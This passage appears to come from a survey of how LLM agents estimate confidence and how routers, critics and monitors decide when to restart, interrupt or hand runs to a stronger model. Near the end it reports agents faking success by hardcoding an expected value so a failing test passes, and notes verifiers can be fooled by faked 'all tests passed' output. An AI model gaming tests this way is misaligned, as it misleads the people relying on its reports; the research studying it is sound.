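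The researchers counted switches by searching the agents' text for phrases such as "let me try a different approach". This method found about three quarters of the switches that people had marked in 200 runs, with almost no false positives. It detected at least one switch in 87% of BrowseComp runs, with an average of 8.5 per run, and in 37% of Humanity's Last Exam runs.

They then measured the rank correlation between confidence and correctness around the last switch in each run. In the five steps before it, the correlation was below 0.15 for every combination of model and benchmark. Five steps after it, the correlation had risen to between 0.3 and 0.5.

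Question difficulty alone could produce this pattern if harder questions cause more switching and also make confidence less reliable. The researchers therefore divided GLM-4.7's BrowseComp questions into three groups by how many of the eight attempts succeeded. In each group, AUROC was between 0.49 and 0.57 just before the last switch and between 0.74 and 0.82 five steps after it.

This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it. Steps after the last switch come later in the run, so confidence may improve only because the agent has gathered more evidence by then. A live router also can't determine whether a switch is the last one.

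### Why coding might differ

An abandoned web search leaves nothing behind, but an agent that has edited files or installed software may have to work around those changes. When changes persist like this, w in the formula should be smaller and early confidence more informative. Li and colleagues tested this with three of their models on TerminalBench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. The table gives the AUROC of stated confidence.

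| Model | Research, halfway | Research, end | Commands, halfway | Commands, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.79 |

Switching was also rarer on the command-line tasks, averaging 2.1 switches per run, as the explanation predicts. But the two kinds of task differ in many other ways, and nobody varied the persistence of actions alone.

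Other coding experiments are less encouraging. The second agent that Kaddour and colleagues used as a judge had an AUROC of 0.51 to 0.64 halfway through a run and did no better on the finished patch (0.51 to 0.58). It could read the code but couldn't run the tests, and the figures are imprecise. Even so, waiting for the end doesn't guarantee a good signal, because a patch can look convincing and be wrong. Estimates made before any work began were slightly better than those made after reading the patch.

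Early prediction can work on some tasks. *Divergent Paths* (2026) reports that a trained predictor stopped 45% of runs early on one set of tool-use tasks, and its predictions for those runs were right 84% of the time. On another set, it stopped 37% of runs early and was right about 90% of them.

### Pausing to reflect or starting again

A router can act on low confidence during the run or after it. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Zhang, Choubey and colleagues, 2026) presents AUQ, a method developed at Salesforce that acts during the run. At each step, the agent proposes an action, states its confidence and explains any doubts. If the confidence is below a threshold, the agent reconsiders the step three times in parallel, with instructions to address those doubts. It then scores each action by adding the confidence of the attempts that chose it and dividing by three. If two attempts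 choose one search with confidences of 0.8 and 0.7, and the third chooses another with 0.95, the first search wins by 0.50 to 0.32. The agent also keeps its past confidence scores and doubts in memory, which can make later steps more cautious.

In its developers' tests, AUQ raised success from 64% to 74% on ALFWorld's household tasks and from 29% to 43% on WebShop, a simulated online shop. On ALFWorld, it fixed 20 of the ordinary agent's 51 failures and turned 5 of its 89 successes into failures. At those rates, reflection would not help an agent that already succeeded about 87% of the time or more. The developers also found what they call delusional confirmation, in which the agent reflects on a doubtful plan and becomes confident in a wrong one. Confidence often rose more in failed runs than in successful ones, so reflecting until confidence is high enough can leave the agent confident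 in a mistake.

*BrowseConf* (Ou, Li and colleagues, 2025) lets the agent finish, then restarts the task if confidence in the answer is below a threshold, up to ten attempts in total. If no attempt passes, the router returns the answer with the highest confidence. The threshold is the lowest one at which accepted answers to a separate set of 500 questions are more accurate than average by a chosen percentage. If the agent is right 30% of the time and the designer asks for a 20% improvement, the accepted answers must be right at least 36% of the time. The method works even though the confidence scores are inflated. Among answers with a stated confidence of 90% to 94%, the better of the two models tested was right only 53% of the time.

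In one version, the new attempt starts with no information from the previous attempt. In another, called BrowseConf-Neg, the agent sees its rejected answers and is told to find a different one.

| Method | gpt-oss-120b on BrowseComp | Average attempts | DeepSeek-V3.1 on BrowseComp-zh | Average attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 33.8% | 1 | 51.1% | 1 |
| Majority vote | 47.5% | 10 | 59.9% | 10 |
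| Restart from scratch | 52.1% | 3.8 | 59.2% | 3.4 |
| BrowseConf-Neg | 54.5% | 3.9 | 54.3% | 3.7 |

Restarting usually matched or beat a majority vote at well under half the cost. Ruling out earlier answers helped in the first case and hurt in the second, possibly because DeepSeek-V3.1 was right more often on its first attempt and so may have had to avoid more correct answers.

Li and colleagues compared AUQ with BrowseConf-Neg using two models on their three benchmarks, counting every step, including reflections and restarts. With a similar number of steps, BrowseConf-Neg was more accurate in all six comparisons, and its accuracy rose steadily as it was allowed more attempts.

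The main reason is probably the quality of the signal. The researchers measured what would happen if a router flagged every run with confidence below 0.9. About 62% of all runs failed. Halfway through a run, the rule caught 96% of the failures, but only 64% of the flagged runs were failures. At the end, it caught 76%, and 88% of the flagged runs were failures. For 100 runs, these averages imply that the halfway rule would flag about 93, including 33 of the 38 that would succeed. The final rule would flag about 54, including about six that succeeded.

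Reflection may also be redundant for a research agent, which already changes direction without prompting. A restart lets the agent begin again and, in BrowseConf-Neg, adds the information that its last answer is doubtful. In one of Ou and colleagues' examples, the first attempt took over 70 steps to reach a wrong answer, and the second found the right one in 18.

The comparison may be somewhat unfair to AUQ. Li and colleagues set its threshold at 0.8, but Zhang and colleagues used 0.85 by default and 0.95 for research tasks. In their ALFWorld tests, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 increased success from 87% to 92% when the agent could see its full history. A higher threshold might help less in web research, where a cut-off of 0.9 flags nearly every run halfway through. Li and colleagues also changed the timing and the response together, so their experiment can't show whether reflecting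 on a finished answer would work as well as restarting.

Restarting a run partway through doesn't seem to help either. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) estimates the effect of restarting runs from the point where a judge model flags an error. With four judges, including GPT-6.1 Sol, restarting lowered the expected success rate by 3 to 8 percentage points. The judges flagged many failed runs late or not at all, and the newest judges would also have restarted eight out of ten successful runs.

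### What a restart assumes

Restarts are safe in these experiments because searching and reading pages changes nothing. The refund agent can't safely repeat a payment, so its router has to either check the confidence before the payment, when the signal may be weaker, or split the task so that every step before the payment can be repeated. A coding agent can restart if it works on a copy of the files that the router can restore. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) describes a system for coding agents that stops doubtful runs early and passes their partial progress to a new attempt.

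Restarting also makes sense only if another attempt has a reasonable chance of success. A high AUROC doesn't guarantee this, because it may come from recognizing hard questions. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues give an example with two coding tasks, each attempted ten times. The agent solved one nine times and the other once. A predictor that scores each attempt by its task's failure rate gets an AUROC of 0.90 over all 20 runs, but it can't tell which attempts at the same task will fail, because it scores them all equally. In their coding data, more than 99.9% of the pairs used to compute the overall AUROC matched runs from different tasks or models.

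The 0.85 for final confidence also pools different questions. If a low score mainly means that the question is hard, a restart will seldom help. Late confidence still separated good runs from bad ones within each difficulty group, which is somewhat reassuring. But GLM-4.7 succeeded only 5% of the time on the hardest group of BrowseComp questions, so most restarts there would be wasted. A designer can check whether restarts help by measuring how often a second attempt succeeds after a low-confidence first one.

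### Finding an error and forecasting a failure

*Self-Evaluating LLMs for Multi-Step Tasks* (Mavi, Jaroria and Sun, 2025), an earlier study, seems to contradict the finding that confidence is little use before the end. It compared one score for a whole record with a score for each step, flagging the record if any step scored too low. The study used conversations in which a model answers a series of questions about a text, and school mathematics problems that it solves with a calculator tool. The table gives the AUROC for detecting errors.

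| Source of the score | Conversations, whole | Conversations, by step | Mathematics, whole | Mathematics, by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained scorer | 0.69 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.67 |
| The model's stated confidence | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.55 |

Scoring each step helped every method on the conversations, which averaged 13.5 answers. The model got 81% of the individual answers right but only 16% of whole conversations, so a single score for a conversation had to account for many possible errors. Results on mathematics were mixed, and GPT-4.1-mini did much better when it judged the whole solution.

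These scorers had an easier task because each answer in a conversation is already right or wrong when the scorer sees it, and the model's later actions can't change that. In the headmaster search, the first two queries weren't mistakes, and their value depended on searches the agent had not yet made. A router that forecasts failure has to predict those later actions as well as judge the past ones.

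In the mathematics results, the benefit of scoring by step depends on what the score is used to detect. The figures in the table are for detecting flawed reasoning. When Mavi and colleagues used the same scores to detect wrong final answers, the trained scorer did almost no better by step than on whole solutions (0.872 against 0.869). In 60 of 879 cases, the model reached the right answer through a faulty step. Scoring by step caught 60% of these, compared with 37% for the whole-solution score. Catching them is useful if a later stage of the pipeline will reuse the working, but if only the answer matters, the router would be rejecting correct answers.

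The same distinction affects how a designer should label past runs. In *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals*, Pan, Shen and colleagues (2026) point out that failed runs often begin with the same sensible steps as successful ones. Labelling every step of a failed run as failing therefore trains a monitor to treat those steps as signs of failure. They instead had a model read each failed run and mark the first serious error that the agent never corrected, then labelled only the steps from there on as failing. At a risk threshold of 0.5, monitors trained on final outcomes stopped about 90% of successful runs, while those trained on the new labels stopped about 28%.

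These labels require hindsight, but the monitor uses only what has happened so far. It checks for loops, repeated actions and error messages, and some versions also check whether the agent would choose the same action if asked again. When Pan and colleagues allowed it to stop at most 20% of successful runs, the version using only observed behaviour caught 43% of the failures, compared with 21% for stated confidence.

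Li and colleagues found a similar advantage when a second model, GLM-5.1, monitored GLM-4.7's BrowseComp runs for repeated failed searches. Halfway through a run, its warnings had an AUROC of 0.68, compared with 0.56 for the agent's stated confidence. At the end, the agent's confidence had the higher AUROC, 0.93 compared with 0.81 for the warnings.

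## A failure predictor that made agents worse

A router that predicts failure accurately can still lower an agent's success rate, because interrupting a run that was going well may spoil it. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) gave three agents a critic that predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.94. Letting the critic intervene lowered the MiniMax-M2.1 agent's success rate from 64% to 38% on HotPotQA, a set of questions whose answers combine facts from several Wikipedia articles.

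The critic was a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, chosen for speed. The researchers trained it on 7,636 steps from runs on HotPotQA and GAIA, labelling each step with the final outcome of its run. When the predicted chance of failure was above 60%, the system intervened with either a rollback or a warning. A rollback undid the agent's last action and let it try again. A warning left the action in place but added a message that the action might lead to failure. The system could intervene up to three times per run.

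The researchers tried both responses with the critic's raw probabilities and with calibrated ones, for four versions in total. The table gives success rates on 100 HotPotQA questions, 30 GAIA tasks and 202 ALFWorld tasks, usually averaged over three runs.

| Benchmark | Agent | Without critic | With critic, worst to best version |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 49.7% to 54.7% |
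| HotPotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 66.7% to 70.3% |
| HotPotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 34.7% to 38.5% |
| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 8.9% to 14.5% |
| GAIA | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 23.3% to 31.1% |
| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 12.2% to 16.7% |
| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 6.9% to 8.6% |
| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 13.4% to 15.8% |
| ALFWorld | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 15.3% to 16.6% |

No version raised success on HotPotQA or GAIA. On ALFWorld, where the agents nearly always failed, most versions helped slightly.

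### Recoveries and disruptions

Vasudev and colleagues compared each task's outcome with and without the critic to see where the losses came from. A recovery is a task that the agent fails alone but completes with the critic, and a disruption is the reverse. In one set of HotPotQA runs with Qwen-3-8B, the 100 questions divided as follows.

| | Fails with critic | Succeeds with critic |
|---|---|---|
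| Fails alone | 35 | 7 |
| Succeeds alone | 11 | 47 |

The critic recovered 7 questions and disrupted 11, so success fell from 58% to 54%.

Let p now be the agent's failure rate without the critic. Let r be the share of those failures that the critic recovers, and d the share of the successes that it disrupts. The success rate changes by

pr − (1 − p)d.

This is positive when pr is greater than (1 − p)d. Moving the terms in p to one side gives p(r + d) > d, so intervening helps when

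p > d/(r + d).

In the example, r is 7/42 = 0.17 and d is 11/58 = 0.19, which gives a threshold of 0.53. The agent fails only 42% of the time, which is below the threshold, so the critic does more harm than good. The same trade-off applies to false alarms when a router checks single steps.

MiniMax-M2.1 has a much higher threshold: it would have to fail about 80% of the time before this critic helped. If its recovery rate is 12%, as the paper reports, the fall in its success rate from 64% to 38% means that the critic disrupted about 47% of its successes. The paper partly attributes the fall to calibration, which cut interventions by 71% for GLM-4.7 but by only 3% for MiniMax-M2.1. Calibration can't be the main reason, because the uncalibrated critic intervened nearly as often for GLM-4.7 (2.5 times per task) as for MiniMax-M2.1 (2.8), and rollbacks still didn't lower GLM-4.7's average success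 on HotPotQA.

These rates are uncertain. An appendix to the paper lists 61 recoveries and 62 disruptions for MiniMax-M2.1 across HotPotQA and GAIA combined. Those counts would leave its success rate almost unchanged. For the other two agents, the appendix lists more recoveries than disruptions, even though their success rates mostly fell.

### A pilot before deployment

Vasudev and colleagues recommend measuring p, r and d on 50 to 100 tasks before switching a critic on. Their own pilot used Qwen-3-8B on 50 ALFWorld tasks. The agent failed 89% of the time, and the critic recovered 12% of the failures and disrupted 56% of the successes. The threshold is 0.56/(0.12 + 0.56) = 0.82, which is below 0.89, so the critic should help. The expected gain is

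0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56 = 0.045,

or about 4.5 percentage points.

The critic helped even though the disruption rate d was almost five times the recovery rate r, because there were far more failures than successes. The percentages fit 150 runs, with 16 recoveries among 134 failures and 9 disruptions among 16 successes. A designer who required r to exceed d would have rejected this critic. At one point the paper equates having more recoveries than disruptions with d/r being below 1, which confuses counts with rates.

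The formula only rearranges the pilot's own results, so the 4.5 points should not count as a successful forecast of the pilot. The real test was the full set of 202 tasks, where the agent succeeded 5.8% of the time without the critic, compared with 10.7% in the pilot. Rollbacks helped, as the pilot predicted, but by only 1 to 2 points, whereas the formula gives about 8 with the new failure rate and the old r and d. Warnings from the uncalibrated critic did best, gaining 2.8 points.

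A small pilot is mainly useful for detecting large losses. With 25 changed outcomes in 150 runs, the standard error of the gain is at least 3.3 points. A pilot of that size can detect a 26-point loss but can't distinguish a 4-point gain from no gain.

Some outcomes would also change without a critic, because agents don't behave identically every time. Qwen-3-8B answered 57% of the HotPotQA questions correctly on average, and at least one of two runs was right on 68%. A second run without the critic would therefore "recover" about 11 questions in 100 and "disrupt" about 11 others, not far from the critic's 7 and 11. This variation cancels out in the net change but inflates both r and d. A designer can measure it by running the pilot's baseline twice.

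A high failure rate alone doesn't justify intervening. Vasudev and colleagues also had Qwen-3-8B write fixes for software issues in a single attempt, without tools, and it failed 90% of the time. Warnings had no effect on success, and rollbacks lowered it from 10.0% to 7.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. Neither gave the agent new information, so r was close to zero and the threshold was close to 1.

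A pilot can also measure which steps are worth interrupting. In *Knowing When to Intervene*, Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026) gave each tool call that an agent proposed a 50% chance of being reviewed. Because the choice was random, comparing reviewed and unreviewed calls of the same kind shows the effect of review. On the retail tasks in τ-bench, review raised success for several kinds of order handling. In ToolSandbox, another test of tool use, the effect varied between agents and between the abilities tested. A router could use such results to review only the kinds of call where review helps.

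### Testing other explanations

A badly tuned critic could also explain the losses, so Vasudev and colleagues varied its settings, mostly with Qwen-3-8B on HotPotQA. They compared the critic's rollbacks with rollbacks triggered by simple rules.

| When the system rolled back an action | Success |
|---|---|
| Never | 57.0% |
| At a random 20% of steps | 48.3% |
| At a random 50% of steps | 41.7% |
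| At random steps, as often as the critic | 49.0% |
| Only after step 5 | 53.0% |
| When the critic's estimate passed 0.6 | 51.0% |
| When the critic's estimate passed 0.7 | 54.0% |

Choosing steps with the critic scored only about two points higher than choosing them at random with the same frequency. Thresholds from 0.4 to 0.9 all gave results below 57%.

The effect of the warning's wording varied by agent. Removing the text of the warning raised Qwen-3-8B's success from 49.7% to 52.0% but lowered GLM-4.7's. Replacing the standard warning with an explanation that the agent's own model wrote for the flagged step raised Qwen-3-8B's success to 54.0%, still below its baseline, and lowered MiniMax-M2.1's from 36.7% to 24.7%.

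A larger critic, with 14 billion parameters, was no better at predicting failure, probably because the training data covered too few tasks. Its best AUROC was 0.927. The researchers didn't let the larger critic intervene, so this experiment doesn't show what a better predictor would achieve.

The AUROC may be misleading because it pools steps from three agents and only 21 test tasks. The critic may have recognized hard tasks more than failing runs. On one set of coding runs, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues got a pooled AUROC of 0.945 from task difficulty alone. In their simulations, stopping runs early was worthwhile only when the AUROC among one model's runs at the same task reached about 0.84 to 0.93, but real early monitors scored 0.50 to 0.55. Vasudev and colleagues did not report this measure for their critic.

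Even perfect prediction would have produced only modest gains with these interventions. If the critic intervened only in runs that would otherwise fail, d would be zero and the gain would be pr. The table compares this maximum gain with the gain from choosing perfectly between two finished runs.

| Agent on HotPotQA | Alone | Perfect failure prediction | Better of two runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 64.7% | 68.0% |
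| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 75.0% | 77.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 68.0% | 75.0% |

Predicting failures perfectly adds 4 to 8 points, while choosing perfectly between two runs adds 7 to 11. This fits the earlier finding that research agents gain more from restarting when they finish with low confidence than from being interrupted. But choosing well is also hard. When only one of the two runs was right, the critic picked it in 7 of 11 cases for GLM-4.7 and 2 of 8 for Qwen-3-8B. Running every task twice also doubles the compute.

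The most that perfect prediction can achieve depends on r, and a generic warning gives the agent little useful information. An intervention that supplied a missing fact or a better action could recover more failures. The experiments cover only three models in one agent framework, so r and d may be quite different for other models or frameworks.

### Why the first two steps did most of the harm

On HotPotQA, every disruption the researchers found was on a question that, without intervention, the agent answered correctly within its first two steps. The agent could often answer without searching. An intervention at that point rejects a finished, correct answer, and the agent may treat the rejection as evidence of a mistake.

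One question was which star of the sitcom *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*. The agent had the correct answer, Laurie Metcalf, but the critic intervened and the agent started searching. The search triggered another intervention, and the agent ran out of steps without answering. For MiniMax-M2.1, the share of HotPotQA runs that ended without an answer rose from 3% to 46%.

The training labels may have contributed, because they marked every step of a failed run as failing, which Pan and colleagues warn against.

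Agents also damage larger pieces of correct work when someone wrongly tells them they have made a mistake. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) tests a rule that an agent must find new, checkable evidence before it undoes verified work. The rule cut every measure of the problem by more than half. The critic's warning alone would not have been enough under this rule, because it contained only a prediction and no evidence.

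Vasudev and colleagues advise against intervening in the first two steps and estimate that this recovers 2 to 3 points on tasks where agents usually succeed. The advice may not hold for other tasks. On ALFWorld, allowing only late interventions removed the critic's benefit, leaving Qwen-3-8B at 4.3% with rollbacks and 5.8% with warnings. Even a one-step difference in timing can matter a lot. In *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (2026), moving a single critique from step 3 to step 4 raised one agent's success on multi-step questions from 17.75% to 30.88%.

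Waiting briefly before intervening is often reasonable, because agents correct many of their own mistakes. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,403 errors by agents using desktop software and websites. The agents fixed 725 of them without help, typically within two or three steps. Recovery rates after an intervention are therefore hard to interpret without comparing them to recovery rates without intervention. *Wink* (2026) reports that coding agents recovered from 91% of detected problems after a single intervention, as judged by a language model, but they would probably have recovered from some of those problems anyway.

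### The Critic Experience Bank

*Critic Experience Bank* (Zeng, Wang et al., 2026) reports more encouraging results from predicting whether each step will advance the task. A critic rates a proposed action before the agent carries it out. After the run, a language model reviews the whole record and labels each step productive or unproductive by majority of five votes. The bank stores the task, the situation, the action, what happened next, the label and the critic's original rating.

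When the agent proposes a new action, the system finds the two most similar productive steps and the two most similar unproductive ones and adds them to the critic's prompt. These examples show how similar actions turned out and where the critic's past ratings were wrong. The method needs no retraining or human labels.

The method had the best or tied for the best calibration error, Brier score and AUROC in all 12 combinations of three models and four kinds of task (recorded web tasks, live web tasks, phone apps and shell commands). On Mind2Web, a set of recorded web tasks, the bank reduced GPT-5.4's calibration error from 0.318 to 0.176 but raised its AUROC only from 0.672 to 0.704. Past experience therefore corrected the critic's overconfidence more than its ranking of steps. Leaving out the unproductive examples raised the calibration error to 0.241.

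Zeng and colleagues estimated the benefit for whole tasks by simulating a reviewer who corrects a fixed number of steps in each run, starting with the lowest-rated. A task succeeds if every step is correct after these changes. The table shows the results on Mind2Web.

| Steps corrected per task | Token probabilities | Stated confidence | Experience bank | Perfect choice of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
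| 0 | 2.1% | 2.1% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| 1 | 4.4% | 4.9% | 5.5% | 9.8% |
| 2 | 9.5% | 11.5% | 12.5% | 21.2% |
| 3 | 20.7% | 22.8% | 23.7% | 34.9% |

Most of the rise comes from the reviewer's corrections themselves. With three corrections, the bank is only 0.9 points better than stated confidence and 3 points better than token probabilities, which rank these steps worse than chance. On the phone tasks, asking the critic to reason before rating a step worked slightly better than the bank with one correction and slightly worse with three.

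The simulation applies corrections to recorded runs of agents that had no reviewer. It assumes that every correction is right and leaves the rest of each run unchanged, so d is zero by construction. It can test whether the critic finds bad steps, but not whether interrupting an agent at those steps would help.

In another test, closer to a real intervention, the agent retried its lowest-rated steps on 200 Mind2Web tasks after a message saying that a reviewer had flagged them. A retry could spoil a correct step as well as repair a wrong one. When the agent retried a quarter of the steps, the share of correct steps rose from 18.3% to 23.4%. The share was 19.7% with randomly chosen steps and 23.6% with perfectly chosen ones.

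This result is compatible with *The Intervention Paradox*, because about 82% of the steps were initially wrong, and the condition favours intervening when the failure rate is high. The scoring also exaggerates the failure rate by counting any action that differs from the recorded one as wrong. A more lenient judge accepted 32% of GPT-5.4's steps on the full set, compared with 19% under the strict rule. Since each retry started from the recorded situation, the test couldn't measure the cascades that hurt MiniMax-M2.1.

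### Predicting the effect of an intervention

Critics can improve results in live runs. *ACRO* (2026) describes a robot controller in which all four critic designs raised success on three simulated tasks. Success also rose with critic accuracy, from 71.1% at an AUROC of 0.886 to 77.6% at 0.939. Four designs are too few to establish a general rule, but the result is evidence that accuracy matters.

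A router can also learn to predict the gain from intervening instead of the chance of failure. In *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected training data on ALFWorld by splitting runs into two copies and letting the agent look at its surroundings again in only one. They deliberately gave some agents outdated or incomplete information. A router trained on the paired outcomes raised success from 70.3% to 73.3% over 300 test runs, turning 11 failures into successes and 2 successes into failures. It never interrupted an agent that had correct information. A simpler router that used only signs of faulty information gained 2 points at a similar intervention rate, so the 1-point advantage of predicting the gain could be due to chance.

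Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *From Uncertainty to Action*, did this on a much larger scale. They took 1,864 runs by two agents and intervened separately at every step before the last with four kinds of help, including advice based on past failures and an action from a stronger model. This produced about 82,000 continuations. Every kind of help lowered the average score of successful runs when given at random steps. The signals that best identified failing runs were not the best at finding the step where help would work. In failed runs that help could rescue, the best steps for intervening were usually in the middle, while the first clear error was often in the last third.

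Their router estimates the gain from intervening at each step and intervenes only when that gain exceeds a threshold, which they set to limit the share of successful runs it interrupts. It improved results in all 12 combinations of agent, benchmark and timing, by 7.8 points on average. One version waits until a run ends, then goes back to the most promising step. On AppWorld, a set of coding tasks in simulated apps, this version raised one agent's success rate from 69.0% to 73.4%. When the researchers trained the same router to predict failure instead, it reached only 69.3%.

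The method takes a lot of compute because it needs many complete continuations for each agent, benchmark and kind of help. It also needs a test environment that the designer can reset to an earlier state.

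## Coding and shell agents: switching to a stronger model during the run

A stronger model can help a struggling agent more than a warning can, because it can supply a better action. When an agent edits files or types shell commands, a router can use the stronger model for a single step and then return to the cheap one, or it can hand over the rest of the run. Switching for single steps keeps expensive calls rare, but the router has to find the right steps, and the cheap model has to build on work it didn't do. A handover needs only one good decision, but every later step then costs more. The up-front routers used for single questions can't do either, because they choose a model before the agent has seen any files or error messages.

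### Borrowing the stronger model for one step

*R2V Agent* (Hemadri, Mohammed and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that uses a stronger model for single steps. The agent normally runs on a small open model with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The researchers first trained this model to imitate successful runs by stronger models, including runs they had replayed with faults such as failing tools and missing output. They then froze the model and trained the router on the failures that remained, so that the router's estimates apply to the model in use.

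At each step, the small model proposes five actions. A verifier, a program of simple checks, scores them, and the best-scoring action becomes the default. The router then uses a small neural network to estimate the chance that the run will fail if the small model continues. The network's 15 input features cover the small model's token probabilities, the average and spread of the verifier's scores, how much the five proposals agree, the number of steps taken, and the length of the context and the goal. If the estimate is above a threshold, the router has the stronger model choose this one action, and the small model resumes at the next step.

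Each step in the training data is labeled by the outcome of its whole run, 1 if the small model failed and 0 if it succeeded. This labels the sensible early steps of a failed run as failures, which Pan and colleagues warn against, but these are the right labels for predicting whether the run will fail. They don't show whether replacing a particular step would save the run, because none of them come from runs in which the stronger model took that step.

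The router's training loss has three parts. The first is the cost of a decision. If p is the estimated chance of failure and y is the label, this cost is

c₁(1 − p) + c₂p + κy(1 − p),

where c₁ and c₂ are the costs of a step by the small and the stronger model, and κ is the penalty for staying with the small model in a run that fails. During training, p also serves as the probability of switching. The second part is the Brier loss, (p − y)², which pushes p towards the true chance of failure, as Hathidara's reward does for stated confidence.

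The third part limits tail risk, the loss in the worst cases. The researchers replayed each task with several random sets of faults. Training penalizes the router if its average loss over the worst fifth of these replays exceeds a limit, to keep it from saving money by ignoring rare but severe faults. On the combined benchmarks, loosening the limit from 0.10 to 0.15 cut the share of switched steps from 27.5% to 21.1% and lowered success from 97.8% to 95.3%. Varying the share of replays counted as worst from a twentieth to a half made little difference.

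Given accurate estimates, the cheapest rule is to switch when

p ≥ (c₂ − c₁)/κ.

This is the basic cost threshold with a perfect backup, written in terms of failure instead of success. The experiments set the stronger model's cost at 50 times the small one's. With c₁ = 1, c₂ = 50 and a penalty of 200, the router would switch when the chance of failure is at least 0.245.

Hemadri and colleagues also prove a limit on the harm from poor calibration. Errors in the risk estimates raise the average cost of a step by at most κ times the average size of the error. The router chooses wrongly only when the threshold lies between the estimate and the true risk, so the distance from the true risk to the threshold is then at most the error in the estimate. With a penalty κ of 200 and an average error of 0.05, the added cost is at most 10 per step, a fifth of the price of a call to the stronger model.

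The cost formula includes no penalty for failures by the stronger model, which amounts to assuming that it never fails. Suppose the small model has a 90% chance of failing a task and the stronger model an 85% chance. Switching then reduces the expected penalty by only 10, at an extra cost of 49, but a router following the formula would still switch. Models tend to fail on the same tasks, so such cases are common on hard tasks. They hardly affected these experiments, because the stronger model succeeded about 98% of the time.

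The table shows success rates averaged over four small models, with the share of steps given to the stronger model in brackets. HumanEval+ contains short Python tasks, TextWorld here means ALFWorld's household tasks, and TerminalBench contains shell tasks.

| Router | HumanEval+ | TextWorld | TerminalBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model only | 91.9% (0%) | 64.6% (0%) | 81.1% (0%) |
| Token entropy | 92.9% (0.8%) | 64.6% (0%) | 87.4% (4.1%) |
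| Hand-written rules | 97.4% (26.6%) | 98.4% (99.9%) | 95.0% (66.0%) |
| R2V-Agent | 94.3% (0.6%) | 98.2% (41.7%) | 93.3% (33.9%) |
| Hindsight | 98.6% (8.1%) | 98.6% (35.4%) | 97.8% (18.4%) |
| Stronger model only | 98.8% (100%) | 98.7% (100%) | 98.1% (100%) |

On TerminalBench, R2V-Agent closed on average about 70% of the gap between the two models while switching a third of the steps. Results varied widely between small models. With Qwen2.5-7B, the agent reached 95.7% by switching 16% of its steps, while with Llama-3.1-8B it had to switch 67% to reach 95.5%.

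The hindsight router marks every step in the runs that the small model is known in advance to fail, so its switching rate is close to the small model's failure rate on each benchmark. In effect, it chooses perfectly which whole runs to hand to the stronger model, but a router that could find the few decisive steps within those runs might need even fewer switches.

Token entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, added nothing on TextWorld, where the threshold chosen on validation data never triggered a switch. A model that can't see part of the room can still be sure of its next command. Other token-probability features were more useful. When the researchers blanked out everything else, the router reached 96.5% with Qwen2.5-7B, though it switched on 64% of the steps. They didn't retrain the router for these tests, so the results show how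 it behaves with missing inputs more than how much information each input contains.

The TerminalBench results deserve the most caution. The test set had only about 14 tasks, each with several sets of faults. Evaluation took less than a minute on an ordinary processor, so it must have relied on recorded runs, which can't fully show how a small model carries on after a stronger one has acted. The verifier's scores also separated successful runs from failed ones only at about chance level (AUROC 0.508). In Li and colleagues' TerminalBench experiment, the agents' own stated confidence halfway through a run did better.

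Part of the verifier's problem may be that it gives high scores to output such as "all tests passed", which an agent can fake. Mane (2026), in *How to cut the cost of running AI agents*, describes a task he designed so that an honest agent would end with a failing test. In 10 of 13 configurations, all using one family of cheap models, the agent made the test pass by writing the expected value directly into the program.

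### Choosing which steps to replace

Replacing single steps works better when the router can tell exactly where the reasoning goes wrong. Mathematics is a good test because researchers have trained process reward models, which score each step of a solution for correctness. *TRIM* (Kapoor, Gupta et al., 2026) used one to check each step of Qwen2.5-3B's solutions. If a step scored below a threshold, Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrote it and the small model continued from there.

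In another version tested, Claude kept control after its first intervention. The table shows how many tokens Claude had to write to close 95% of the accuracy gap between the models, as a share of what it would write working alone.

| Benchmark | Claude rewrites single steps | Claude takes over the rest |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 25% | 39% |
| AIME, a harder competition | 43% | 68% |
| OlympiadBench | 47% | 66% |

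Rewriting single steps was cheaper because the solution often continued correctly after one correction. At one threshold on AIME, 37 of the 49 extra problems that the pair solved needed at most three rewritten steps.

Rewriting the latest step because it scored low wastes money if an earlier mistake has already ruined the solution. Kapoor and colleagues therefore built a router that distinguishes three situations: every step so far is right, only the latest step is wrong, or an earlier step was wrong. It treats the scores as noisy evidence about which situation holds and plans its spending over the remaining steps. On AIME, this cut Claude's share of the tokens from 43% to 28%. The router assumes that a solution never recovers from an earlier error, which is too pessimistic for agents that can undo their mistakes.

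Another version of the router learned by trial and error, using the process reward model's latest score, its lowest earlier score, and the length and position of the step. When the researchers deliberately degraded the process reward model, this router worked much better than the simple threshold, needing 45% of Claude's tokens on OlympiadBench instead of 83%.

These savings may not carry over to shell agents. On the mathematics benchmarks, the lowest step score separated right solutions from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.94, compared with 0.508 for the TerminalBench verifier. An earlier shell command may also have changed files that the stronger model then has to repair, whereas a wrong line of algebra affects only the solution.

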